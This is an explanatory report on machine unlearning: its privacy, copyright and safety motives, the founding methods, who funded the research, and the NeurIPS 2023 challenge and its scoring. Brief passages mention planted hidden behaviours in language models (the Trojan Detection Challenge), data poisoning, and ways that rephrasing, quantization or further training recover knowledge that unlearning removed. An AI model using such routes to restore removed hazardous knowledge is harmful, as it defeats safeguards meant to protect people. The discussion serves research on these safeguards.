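# Who funds and organizes machine unlearning research: communities, competitions and grants

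## What machine unlearning is and why people want it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects it, using less computation than training the model again. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Training adjusts its weights, often millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. Deleting an example from a database afterwards does not change the weights. Nobody can remove the example by deleting one part of the weights either, because each example slightly changes a great many weights and each weight is affected by a great many examples.

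*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most early work on unlearning to data-protection rules, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Researchers have since proposed using unlearning to remove copyrighted books and artistic styles, and to prevent dangerous uses or behaviour of AI, for example by removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. How far safety has replaced privacy as the field's main purpose is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as unlearning.

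### A photo classifier and a deletion request

Suppose a company with a photo app has trained a classifier on 100,000 of its users' pictures. A classifier is a model that gives each picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as "beach", "dog" or "wedding". One user, Anna, closes her account and asks the company to delete her 60 pictures. Those 60 are the forget set, the training examples whose effect on the model should be removed. The other 99,940 are the retain set, the examples whose effect should stay. The company can quickly delete Anna's files, but that doesn't change the classifier, which has already learned from them.

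The obvious remedy is to discard the classifier and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. Anna's pictures have no influence on the new weights, so researchers use a model retrained this way as the standard for judging methods that need less computing. Retraining a small classifier may take a few hours of computing. For today's largest models it is often prohibitively expensive, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out. A developer can save up requests and handle them in batches, but must still retrain for each batch.

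A classifier retrained without Anna's picture of her dog will very probably still label it "dog", because the retain set contains plenty of other dogs. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a memorization score, which is the chance that a model gives an example its training label when the example was in the training data, minus the chance when it was not. If those chances are 97% and 96% for the dog, the score is 0.01, and unlearning the picture should change next to nothing. Now suppose Anna once tagged a picture of her iguana as "dog". A classifier that trained on it might repeat the mistake 90% of the time and one that never saw it 5% of the time. The score is then 0.85, and proper unlearning should largely remove the mistake. Unlearning has to remove only what the model learned from the forget set and would not have learned from the other pictures.

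Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining on the retain set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) outlines the common scheme, in which the developer splits the training data into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. If the photo company had used ten equal shards and put all of Anna's pictures in one, it would have to retrain only that shard's model, which would take roughly a tenth of the computation of full retraining.

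Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights until it is close to a retrained model. The developer might train the model a little further on the retain set, increase its error on the forget set, or add random noise to the weights. This is the only option for a model trained in the ordinary way, since the data has to be split into shards before training starts.

"Close" needs a definition. Training is partly random, because the starting weights and the order of the pictures vary, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. The comparison is therefore between the whole range of models that each procedure might produce. Write A(D∖F) for the model that comes from retraining on the data D without the forget set F, and U for the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible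 models,

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the two ranges are identical and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, neither procedure can make any outcome more than about 11% more likely than the other does. The formula is based on differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any one person's data can change a result. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also accept other measures of distance, as long as the comparison is always with retraining.

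Proofs of this kind rest on assumptions that practical systems do not always meet, so researchers also run tests. The usual one is membership inference, which tests whether a given example was in a model's training data. An attacker looks at how the classifier responds to Anna's picture and guesses whether the classifier was trained on it. The guess can be good because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. If the unlearning worked, the attacker should no longer be able to tell that the forget set had been in the training data (Pedregosa and Triantafillou, 2023, *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*). For example, if Anna's 60 pictures are mixed with 60 similar ones that the company never used, the attacker should be right about half the time. A failed attack is only moderate evidence, though, since a better attack may succeed. Unlearning can also go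 too far. If the classifier does much worse on Anna's pictures than a retrained one would, the difference reveals that she asked for deletion.

Pedregosa and Triantafillou describe forgetting, usefulness and efficiency as conflicting objectives of unlearning. Full retraining achieves complete forgetting and keeps the classifier accurate, but it is slow. Adding noise to the weights is fast but reduces accuracy. Much of the technical literature proposes different trade-offs among these objectives.

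### Privacy, copyright and safety

The privacy argument for unlearning rests on the right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten, in Article 17 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. People can demand that an organization delete their personal data, with exceptions for such things as legal obligations, the public interest and some research. According to Bogen and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering both the pictures and any model that learned from them, but this reading is still very much open to debate. Taken to its limit, it would require the photo company to scrap its classifier over 60 pictures, which Bogen and colleagues consider over-broad. Unlearning appeals to researchers as a middle course between scrapping the model and ignoring the request.

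Regulators have been more cautious than researchers about what is technically possible. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, adopted draft guidance on the personal data that developers collect from the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) treat a model's memorizing and reproducing of such data as an additional risk to people's rights. The National Law Review's commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) reads the draft as an admission that developers cannot at present really delete personal data from a trained model, and objects that output filters leave the data in the weights. On that reading, the practical step for developers is to keep a good record of their precautions. The draft may still change, but if it does not, companies are under less legal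 pressure to pay for true unlearning than introductions to unlearning papers usually suggest.

For privacy, unlearning succeeds if the model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never had the data, and membership inference is a suitable test for this. If Anna's complaint is that the company used her pictures without her consent, it doesn't matter what the model can still do. The hard part is deciding what belongs in the forget set. Her own uploads are easy to list, but Bogen and colleagues ask what should happen to family photos, or to pictures in which the person is in the background.

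Copyright holders object both to the use of their works in training and to outputs that come too close to those works. In the United States, a court asks whether an output is "substantially similar" in expression to the original, which no formula can settle. Researchers instead measure things they can count, such as how many words of a novel the model reproduces in order when given the preceding passage. Matching a model retrained without the disputed works is not always an adequate standard of success, because such a model can still produce similar outputs. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures are people's own photographs that happen to show him. Blocking everything that resembles the character would go too far, since the law permits some parody and criticism.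 Success for copyright is therefore a matter of degree, and a court may end up judging whether the developer made a reasonable effort.

Proponents of the safety argument hope to remove hazardous knowledge from a general-purpose model and leave the rest alone. Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, such as parts of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Unlearning succeeds if the model gives no useful help to a person with bad intentions, and it hardly matters which documents the knowledge came from. Researchers commonly measure this with multiple-choice questions on the dangerous subjects. A good result is a score near the guessing rate, 25% with four options, with scores on ordinary subjects unchanged. Membership inference is the wrong test here because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, an attacker may fail to recognize any example in the forget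 set as training data while the model keeps the same knowledge from other examples.

The safety standard raises two difficulties. First, it is hard to decide which knowledge counts as hazardous, since a student can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, which nobody wants to remove from a model. Second, the standard assumes that someone will try to get around the unlearning. A user can type the missing facts into the prompt, and someone with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights as well as its answers, can train it further. Bogen and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on harmless, unrelated text restored abilities that unlearning had apparently removed.

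These standards partly explain who is interested. A company that receives deletion requests wants a cheap method and a result it can show to a regulator. The privacy standard also suits academic work and open contests, because it can be tested on a classifier small enough for a university group to retrain many times. Developers facing copyright suits have a commercial reason to fund their own research. Hazardous knowledge worries people who have never trained a model and have no legal duty to act, including charitable donors and governments.

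### Removing data and suppressing outputs

In their position paper, Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, a distinction that complicates all three arguments. Removal eliminates the effect of chosen training data on the model's weights, while suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in the model's outputs, whatever the weights contain.

The distinction hardly comes up with the photo classifier, because it outputs only a short list of labels and nobody fears that it will output Anna's address. A language model can produce any text, so people began to care about its outputs as well as its training data. The forget set also became hard to define, because a fact about a person or a virus may appear in thousands of documents in different words, or follow from other facts without appearing anywhere. Academic researchers usually work on a large model that somebody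 else trained, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that in such cases the forget set may contain texts that were never in the training data. Since these researchers can't retrain the model either, changing its outputs is often the only goal they can pursue.

If a language model gives out a private person's phone number, its developer can try to stop it in several ways. The developer can train the model to assign the number a low probability, or disturb the internal signals that the question sets off so that the answer comes out garbled. The developer can also teach the model a false number, train it to reply that it does not know, or leave the weights alone and put a filter between the model and the user. Yoon and colleagues find all of these methods described as unlearning in the research literature, although none is designed to make the model match one that never saw the number.

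Suppression leaves traces in a model. Yoon and colleagues report that rephrasing a question or asking it in another language is often enough to recover supposedly forgotten content. So is quantization, which rounds a model's weights to make it smaller, or a small amount of extra training. They also describe a model trained on someone's mathematical reasoning without permission. Its developer could make it fail the questions in that dataset and claim success, while the model still solved other hard problems with the skill it had gained. A filter must recognize the phone number to block it, so the information stays somewhere in the system. It also gives no protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

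Removal also has limits, because a model may produce information it never saw. It may produce a person's phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like, or correctly guess a person's illness from what it learned about similar people and from details that a user supplies. For someone who wants a fact kept quiet, suppression may therefore be more useful than removal, and courts sometimes take a similar view. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google should hide certain search results from users in the EU, but the ruling did not necessarily require the company to delete the underlying data. A lawyer could reasonably regard that as forgetting, though a computer scientist who insists on the retraining standard would not.

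### How the research gets paid for and organized

Companies fund much of the work by employing researchers, giving them computing power and letting them publish some of the results. University groups depend more on grants. Typically, a public agency funds a professor for several years, and the professor pays doctoral students from the grant. The grant may cover privacy or computer security in general, with unlearning as one of several topics. Philanthropic grants tend to be smaller and can go directly to an individual or a young non-profit. Some donors use regranting, in which they give money to chosen individuals, who decide which projects receive it.

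Other arrangements, such as competitions and workshops, involve little money but still influence what people work on. In a competition, or shared task, all teams work on the same data and are scored the same way. The organizers supply the data, the scoring program and sometimes the computing, while the teams mostly work without pay, so a modest prize can attract far more work than the same money would buy. A workshop is usually a day of talks and short papers attached to a large conference. It costs little, and in its call for papers the organizers publicly describe what they think the field is about.

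Philanthropic donors often publish each grant's recipient and amount, and public agencies keep searchable records, but hardly any company discloses what it spends on a single research topic. A count of published grants will therefore probably overstate AI-safety philanthropy's share of machine unlearning research and understate the share of company-funded work on deletion.

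## The privacy and security researchers who started the field, 2015 to 2022

Researchers have been able to remove single examples from certain small models since at least 2000, and did so mostly to speed up accuracy checks or correct wrong labels. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang of Columbia University introduced the name "machine unlearning", and the argument that people may be entitled to it, in May 2015 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Over the next six years, groups at Stanford, Cornell, Facebook, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Toronto made it a small research field. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists two methods from before 2019 and at least nine from 2021.

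### Sums and clusters

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) argued that systems should be able to forget data for the sake of privacy, security and usability. On privacy, they cited the many users who deleted their Facebook accounts after the company changed its privacy policy. On security, they described a malware detector that stays unreliable until it forgets the misleading examples an attacker has slipped into its training data. On usability, they described a member of their lab who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after he deleted the search from his history.

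A simple average illustrates their method. Suppose a website predicts your rating of a film by averaging 1,000 earlier ratings. If it stores their sum and count, it can delete one rating by subtracting it from the sum, subtracting one from the count and dividing again. Cao and Yang rewrote more complicated learning algorithms to compute the model from only a small number of such sums. They tried this on a recommendation system, a spam filter and two malware detectors, changing less than 1% of the code in each. Retraining one detector, Zozzle, on data from the Chinese company Huawei took more than a day. With the sums in place, removing the effect of a misleading example took less than a second.

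A more pressing reason to forget came from medicine. UK Biobank holds the genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, who may withdraw at any time. *Making AI Forget You* (2019), by Ginart, Guan and colleagues at Stanford, reprinted an email in which the Biobank told researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on these records. The paper, presented at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required exact unlearning.

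They achieved this for k-means clustering, which sorts records into groups and represents each group by the average of its members, called its centre. One version of their algorithm rounds the centres to points on a grid. Removing one record from an average of thousands hardly moves the average, so the rounded centre usually stays where it was and nothing needs recomputing. If the rounded centre would move, the algorithm starts again from scratch. The other version divides the records into parts, clusters each part separately and then clusters the resulting centres, so a deletion affects only one part and the final clustering. Over 1,000 deletions, the two versions were on average more than 100 times faster than retraining after each one. Rounding was 584 times faster on a dataset of a million records with few features each, but only about twice as fast on images of handwritten digits, which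 have many more features.

### SISA: retraining one part of a model

Neither approach carries over easily to deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image and language systems. A network learns in many small steps, and each step depends on all the earlier ones, so a short list of sums can't replace the data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by organizing the training in advance so that each example can influence only a small part of the system. Most of them worked with Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute there. Their method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), is the best-known version of the sharding scheme described earlier. They published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021.

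With the photo company's 100,000 pictures and 20 shards, it works as follows:

1. The company divides the pictures at random into 20 shards of 5,000, with each picture in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information during training.
3. To label a new picture, it runs all 20 models and chooses the label with the most votes.
4. When someone asks it to delete a picture, it finds the right shard, removes the picture and retrains that one model on the remaining 4,999.

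The guarantee is exact because the deleted picture never influenced the other 19 models. But it is relative to a fresh set of 20 small models, not to a single model trained on all the pictures, which would usually be more accurate.

One deletion therefore costs 1/20 of the data, or 5%. Twenty deletions handled one at a time cost about 20 × 5%, the same as one full retraining. The company does better by collecting the requests and retraining each affected shard once. A random request misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so all twenty miss it with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. On average the batch affects 20 × (1 − 0.95^20) = 12.8 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues give the general formula for the expected number of examples to retrain on, with N examples, S shards and K requests:

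N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

For the photo company this comes to about 64,100 pictures, so SISA saves only a little over a third of the work of full retraining. With 60 requests, the average rises to 19.1 of the 20 shards and the saving almost disappears. This agrees with the SISA paper's rule of thumb that sharding helps when there are fewer than three requests per shard.

The formula treats each deleted picture as a separate random request. If the company scattered Anna's 60 pictures at random, her request alone would affect about 19 shards, compared with one if it kept them together. A developer who wants to use SISA therefore needs to know before training which examples belong to the same person.

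Slicing reduces retraining time further. The company divides each shard of 5,000 into, say, 50 slices of 100 pictures. It trains the model on the first slice and saves a copy of the weights, then trains on the first two slices and saves another copy, and so on through all 50. If a deleted picture was in slice 30, the company retrains from the copy it saved after slice 29. For a randomly placed picture, the average speed-up can never exceed 1.5 times, because the late stages of training use the most data and so take most of the time. The company must also store all the copies.

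Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA using 20 shards with 50 slices. It handled a batch of 8 deletions from shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute such losses to the small number of examples of each category in a shard. With 20 shards, each shard has about 64 pictures per category for ImageNet but about 3,000 for the house numbers.

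The loss was much smaller when they started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used SISA only to adapt it to a smaller dataset. With ten shards, the top-five score fell by less than one point. But this approach relies on nobody asking to delete any of the ImageNet data.

Sharding and slicing help only when deletions are rare. The paper puts the limit at about 0.003% of the dataset, which would be three pictures for the photo company. It treats this limit as realistic because Google's figures on the right to be forgotten suggested a rate nearer one in a million. But those figures count requests to hide search results, so they are a weak guide to how many people would ask a company to delete training data.

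SISA has lasted partly because it is easy to explain. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that the version without slices works with any model, including decision trees. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still builds on it to remove a whole category of pictures.

### Certified removal and differential privacy

While the Toronto group was working on SISA, three researchers at Facebook AI Research and a doctoral student at Cornell University developed an approximate method with a mathematical guarantee. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) called this guarantee certified removal in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. The guarantee consists of the two (ε, δ) inequalities already given for approximate unlearning, applied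 to a single deleted example.

Differential privacy uses the same inequalities but applies them at training time and to every example at once. If the photo company had trained its classifier with differential privacy, the result would be almost the same with or without any given picture, and a request to delete one picture would require no action. This lowers accuracy, because the training must hide the influence of every example, including those that nobody ever asks to delete. Guo and colleagues looked for methods between differential privacy and full retraining. Removal can be much easier to achieve than differential privacy. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training pictures and gives a new picture the label of the most similar ones. Deleting a stored picture removes it perfectly, with ε equal to zero, although such a classifier is not differentially private at all.

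Their method works on linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. A spam filter that gives every word a score is an example. The method first estimates where the weights would have settled without the deleted example, using a single correction known as a Newton step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here w* is the vector of trained weights, and Δ is the pull that the deleted example exerted on them. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error on the remaining examples curves around w*. Dividing the pull by the curvature gives roughly how far the weights should move.

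The estimate is usually a little off, and even a tiny error can reveal that the removed example was in the training data. Suppose the word "iguana" appeared in only one person's email. A filter trained without that email would give "iguana" a weight of exactly zero, so a weight of 0.001 after the removal proves that the email was in the training data. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the training error from the start, which shifts all the weights by an unpredictable amount. If this shift is large compared with the error left by the Newton step, an attacker can't tell the two apart. The method tracks the total error, which grows with each deletion. Once the total exceeds what the random shift can hide, the developer has to retrain from scratch, which resets the total.

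In an experiment on photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, preparing the model for deletion reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. But the model could then handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, at about half a second each instead of two minutes. Unusual examples were the hardest to remove. Among handwritten digits, misshapen threes and eights had moved the weights much more than typical ones.

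Researchers disagreed about whether such a guarantee was good enough. Bourtoule and colleagues argued that a person who asks for deletion is owed a model on which the data has no influence, so ε must be zero, and a differentially private model with ε equal to zero cannot learn anything. They also objected that Guo and colleagues' method worked only for simple models. The case for certified removal is that its small remaining risk has a known size, and that SISA's stricter guarantee lowers accuracy much more on difficult tasks. Guo and colleagues thought that weaker definitions might satisfy some data owners. What a deletion request requires is partly a legal and moral question, so neither group could settle it with a proof.

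The connection with differential privacy attracted theorists because they could reuse its results on how much noise hides a change of a given size and how the risk adds up over many releases of a model. Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi of the University of Pennsylvania took up the problem in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), published at a conference on learning theory. Roth had written a standard textbook on differential privacy with Cynthia Dwork, one of its inventors. The paper's algorithm trains the current model for a few more steps on the remaining data and adds noise before release. For models with a well-behaved, bowl-shaped training error, the three researchers proved that neither the running time per deletion nor the loss of accuracy has to grow as requests accumulate. This avoids the limited budget in Guo and colleagues' method.

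Aditya Golatkar, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto at UCLA applied a weaker form of the same idea to deep networks in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2020), presented at a major computer-vision conference. They changed a network's weights so that any test of them would give nearly the same result as a test of the weights of a network trained without the deleted data.

### How the founders justified the work, and what they left out

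Most of the founders cited data-protection law. Cao and Yang cited the 2014 ruling of the EU's highest court on the right to be forgotten, after which Google removed 171,183 links by October of that year. Ginart and colleagues cited the GDPR and legal scholars who doubted that an AI system could ever fulfil the aims of the right to be forgotten. Bourtoule and colleagues added the privacy laws of California and Canada. Guo and colleagues, the only group with authors at a large internet company, named no law and wrote instead of "good data stewardship". The 2014 ruling concerned search results, not trained models. The UK Biobank email is better evidence that unlearning was needed, because it reached people who were training models.

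Unlearning research addressed safety, in a broad sense, from the beginning. Cao and Yang considered removing an attacker's examples from a malware detector as important as protecting privacy, and they built new attacks on three of their four test systems to show the danger. Guo and colleagues also mentioned poisoned data. Bourtoule and colleagues left this use aside because repairing a poisoned model doesn't require a guarantee as strict as theirs, but they suggested that unlearning could later help developers patch faulty models. These uses protect a model from attackers. None of the four groups proposed removing knowledge to protect people from what a model could do, and they tested classifiers, clustering algorithms and recommenders, which could not have explained how to make a weapon.

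They also left practical gaps. Ginart and colleagues assumed one model, one database and one record per request, and acknowledged that real organizations are more complicated. Bourtoule and colleagues assumed that the company is honest, since users cannot check whether it retrained the right shard, and suggested that regulators could audit the code. Guo and colleagues described the images used to train the network underlying their scene classifier as public data that would not need removal. But these included a billion pictures from Instagram, which Facebook owned and whose users can ask for deletion.

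Deleting a person's data from a model can reveal information about them. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes an attack that compares a model's answers before and after a deletion. If only the answers about iguanas change, the attacker has learned something about that person. The attack worked less well against SISA with five shards, probably because averaging over five models reduces the effect of each example.

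### Who paid

The acknowledgements and affiliations of four founding papers show mostly public money and university employers.

| Paper | Where the authors worked | Funders they named |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Yang (2015) | Columbia University | US Air Force Research Laboratory, Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Office of Naval Research, National Science Foundation (NSF), Sloan Research Fellowship |
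| Ginart and colleagues (2019) | Stanford University | NSF, US National Institutes of Health, Office of Naval Research, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Chan-Zuckerberg Initiative |
| Guo and colleagues (2020) | Cornell University, Facebook AI Research | None |
| Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) | University of Toronto, Vector Institute, University of Wisconsin–Madison | CIFAR (a Canadian research organization), Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the Vector Institute's sponsors, NSF |

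Much of this money was not for unlearning. The Sloan fellowship and the Canadian chair that CIFAR funds support a researcher rather than a project. Military agencies were among the first to pay for unlearning research, but they had not necessarily asked for it. The numbers of Cao and Yang's awards from the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Navy contain the years 2010 to 2012, so these agencies were probably paying for broader work on computer systems before the idea of unlearning existed.

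After the 2015 paper, Cao, who had moved to Lehigh University, and Yang received a four-year, $1.2 million NSF grant for unlearning, according to Lehigh's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. This came to about $300,000 a year between two universities. They planned to extend the method to other systems and to test statistically whether a system had really forgotten. The justification combined privacy and security, as it had in the original paper.

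Company money is much harder to trace. Eighteen people wrote the four papers, and three of them listed a company as their employer, all Facebook and all on one paper. This is a minimum, since companies also contributed in ways that papers seldom list as funding. Cao and Yang's experiments used more than 100,000 malware samples from Huawei, and Bourtoule and colleagues relied on request figures published by Google researchers. Some of the Vector Institute's sponsors are companies, but a general thank-you to sponsors doesn't show how much of their money went into SISA. Achille and Soatto have worked for Amazon's cloud business as well as UCLA, and researchers with two employers rarely record which one paid for a particular month's work.

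University groups with public grants did most of the founding work that can be traced, and Facebook paid for a substantial part of the work on certified removal. The amount Facebook spent is unknown because it went mainly to salaries and computing.

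## The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge

In 2023 company researchers took a much more public part in the field. Eleni Triantafillou and Fabian Pedregosa of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and twelve colleagues organized the first competition on machine unlearning as part of that year's NeurIPS conference. Teams had to take a model that guesses people's ages from photographs of their faces and make it forget some of those people. More than 1,000 teams entered. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) later re-tested the best entries much more thoroughly than the contest had allowed.

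### The organizers, the money and the privacy motive

NeurIPS (2023) listed fourteen organizers for the challenge in its programme of competitions. Seven worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and two of those seven also worked for academic institutions, including the University of Montreal and Université Paris-Saclay. The other organizers came from the University of Warwick, the University of Barcelona, the Computer Vision Center near Barcelona, Paris-Saclay and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs machine-learning contests, also took part. The academic partners supplied the data. Jun Wan of the Chinese institute and Sergio Escalera of Barcelona had helped to create CASIA-SURF, the collection of face photographs used in the contest, which was originally made to train systems that tell real faces from fake ones.

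Little public information is available about the challenge's funding. NeurIPS left prizes to each contest's organizers and their sponsors. The findings paper confirms that the organizers awarded prizes but does not give the amount or identify who paid. Google probably paid for most of the computing, because it owns Kaggle, the contest website that ran every team's code on its own machines. Each submission was allowed up to eight hours on a machine with a graphics processor, so the 1,923 submissions could have used up to about 15,400 machine-hours, not counting the final scoring.

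Google presented the contest as a privacy project. In their announcement, Pedregosa and Triantafillou argued that deleting a person's data from a database is not enough because of membership inference. They named no law, but the Machine Unlearning Competition website cited the GDPR and Canada's privacy act, and the NeurIPS abstract described the field as a response to the right to be forgotten. In the trade press, Cooke (2023) wrote in *Google launches "machine unlearning" competition to protect data privacy* that the aim was to make AI systems comply with data-protection rules.

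Google lost the 2014 right-to-be-forgotten case in the EU's highest court, and Pedregosa described the case in a talk about the contest. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who had once been in financial difficulty, wanted Google to stop showing an old newspaper notice about the auction of his property. Pedregosa then asked how a company could delete such information from a model. But the June announcement mentioned no Google product waiting for the results, so it is weak evidence that the company needed the methods itself.

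Safety was a side issue in the challenge. Pedregosa and Triantafillou listed removing harmful or manipulated training data among the other uses of unlearning, along with correcting outdated information and unfair biases. The same NeurIPS programme had a separate contest for people concerned about dangerous AI behaviour, the Trojan Detection Challenge, which researchers from the non-profit Center for AI Safety helped organize. Its teams searched language models for deliberately planted hidden behaviours but did not have to make the models unlearn anything.

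### Dates and entrants

Pedregosa and Triantafillou announced the contest on 29 June 2023 and planned to accept entries from mid-July to mid-September. They released practice material straight away. The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge's *Starting kit now available* (2023) offered a notebook that runs a simple unlearning method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and scores the method with a membership inference attack.

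Submissions did not open until 11 September. Pedregosa later said the delay was three months, but by the announced dates it was about two. The website and a message from Triantafillou to the contest's mailing list (2023) gave the closing date as 27 November, while the findings paper gives 30 November. During this main phase, teams could submit code and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In the final phase, the organizers rescored the entries on a new split of the data. Members of the leading teams, including Doun Lee, Sebastian Oleszko and Seifeddine Achour, presented their methods at the conference session *Highlights of top submitted unlearning algorithms* (2023).

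According to Pedregosa's slides, 5,161 people registered. Of these, 1,338 from 72 countries submitted entries, in 1,121 teams. It was the first Kaggle contest for 500 of those who submitted, 44 of whom finished in the top 100. The contest's prizes and leaderboard therefore attracted many people who had probably never worked on unlearning.

### The task

The organizers' dataset contains about 30,400 face photographs, each labelled with one of ten age groups. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small and widely used image network, on most of these photographs. This original model chose the right age group for 98.98% of its training photographs and 96.43% of those held back for testing.

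The organizers then simulated deletion requests from some of the people in the training data. The forget set contained nearly 500 pictures, about 2% of the training data. Each person's pictures went entirely into either the forget set or the retain set, because removing only some of them would not satisfy a deletion request.

Participants had to submit their unlearning code and never saw the photographs, the original model or the retrained ones, whereas in an ordinary Kaggle contest teams download the data and upload their predictions. Many practised on CIFAR-10 and hoped their methods would also work on faces. The organizers also concealed the exact scoring tests so that teams would develop methods that forget well in general instead of exploiting the details of a test.

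A time limit prevented teams from winning by simply retraining the model from scratch. Kaggle ran each team's code 512 times and rejected it if the runs together took more than eight hours, or about 56 seconds each. The limit was roughly 20% of the time needed to retrain according to the organizers' documents, though Pedregosa's slides give 10%.

According to Pedregosa, the organizers feared before the competition opened that nobody would beat their simple baseline, or that somebody would exploit a loophole in the scoring and win without unlearning anything. The baseline trains the original model for one more pass through the retain set, in the hope that it will forget the rest. About 40% of the entries on the leaderboard beat it.

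### How the organizers scored an entry

The score is based on the two (ε, δ) inequalities given earlier for approximate unlearning, in which a smaller ε means that unlearned and retrained models are harder to tell apart. Nobody can calculate ε directly for an arbitrary piece of code, so the organizers estimated it by experiment. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) set out the procedure in advance. It works as follows:

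1. The organizers train 512 models from scratch on the retain set, each with different random choices. These models show how a network behaves if it has never seen the forget set.
2. They run the team's code 512 times on the original model, which gives 512 unlearned models.
3. They show one picture from the forget set to all 1,024 models and record how confident each model is in the correct age group.
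4. They try many simple rules for guessing, from that confidence alone, whether a model is unlearned or retrained.
5. They convert the error rates of the most successful rule into a value of ε for that picture.
6. They convert ε into points, and average the points over the whole forget set.
7. They reduce the result if the unlearned models are less accurate than the retrained ones.

The rules in step 4 use either one cut-off or two. A rule with one cut-off might classify every model with a confidence above 0.8 as "unlearned", while a rule with two cut-offs tests whether the confidence lies between them. The organizers added the second type because some methods produce models whose confidence clusters tightly in the middle of the retrained models' wider range, and a single cut-off cannot separate two such groups well. Taking the best of many rules makes the test stricter.

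Each rule makes two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. If the two groups were identical, no rule could make both rates small. The estimate of ε is

ε = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] },

where δ is a small constant that the organizers fix in advance. Suppose that the best rule for a certain picture wrongly takes 10% of the unlearned models for retrained ones, and 30% of the retrained models for unlearned ones. With δ set to zero, the first expression is ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3 = 1.10, and the second is ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7 = 1.95. The larger value counts, so ε is 1.95. The number 7 has a simple meaning. The rule gives the verdict "retrained" for 70% of the retrained models but only 10% of the unlearned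 ones, so that verdict is seven times as likely for a model that never saw the picture.

With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so a finite estimate of ε can't go much above ln 512, or 6.24. If a rule makes no errors, the organizers set ε to infinity. If just one of the two error rates is zero, they ignore the rule because they assume a larger sample would have contained some errors.

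A picture with ε below 0.5 gets 1 point, and the points halve at every further step of 0.5, so a picture between 0.5 and 1 gets half a point and the picture in the example, at 1.95, gets 0.125. The formula printed in the findings paper, read literally, would double every picture's points, but the text numbers the steps from one, which agrees with the 2023 document. Doubling would not change the ranking. This scale favours uneven forgetting, because one picture with ε of 0.4 gets as many points as eight pictures at 1.95. A method that forgets a few people almost perfectly can beat one that forgets everybody moderately well.

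The average number of points is the forgetting quality, F. The final score is

The challenge's final score multiplied F, a measure of forgetting quality, by the ratio of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test images.

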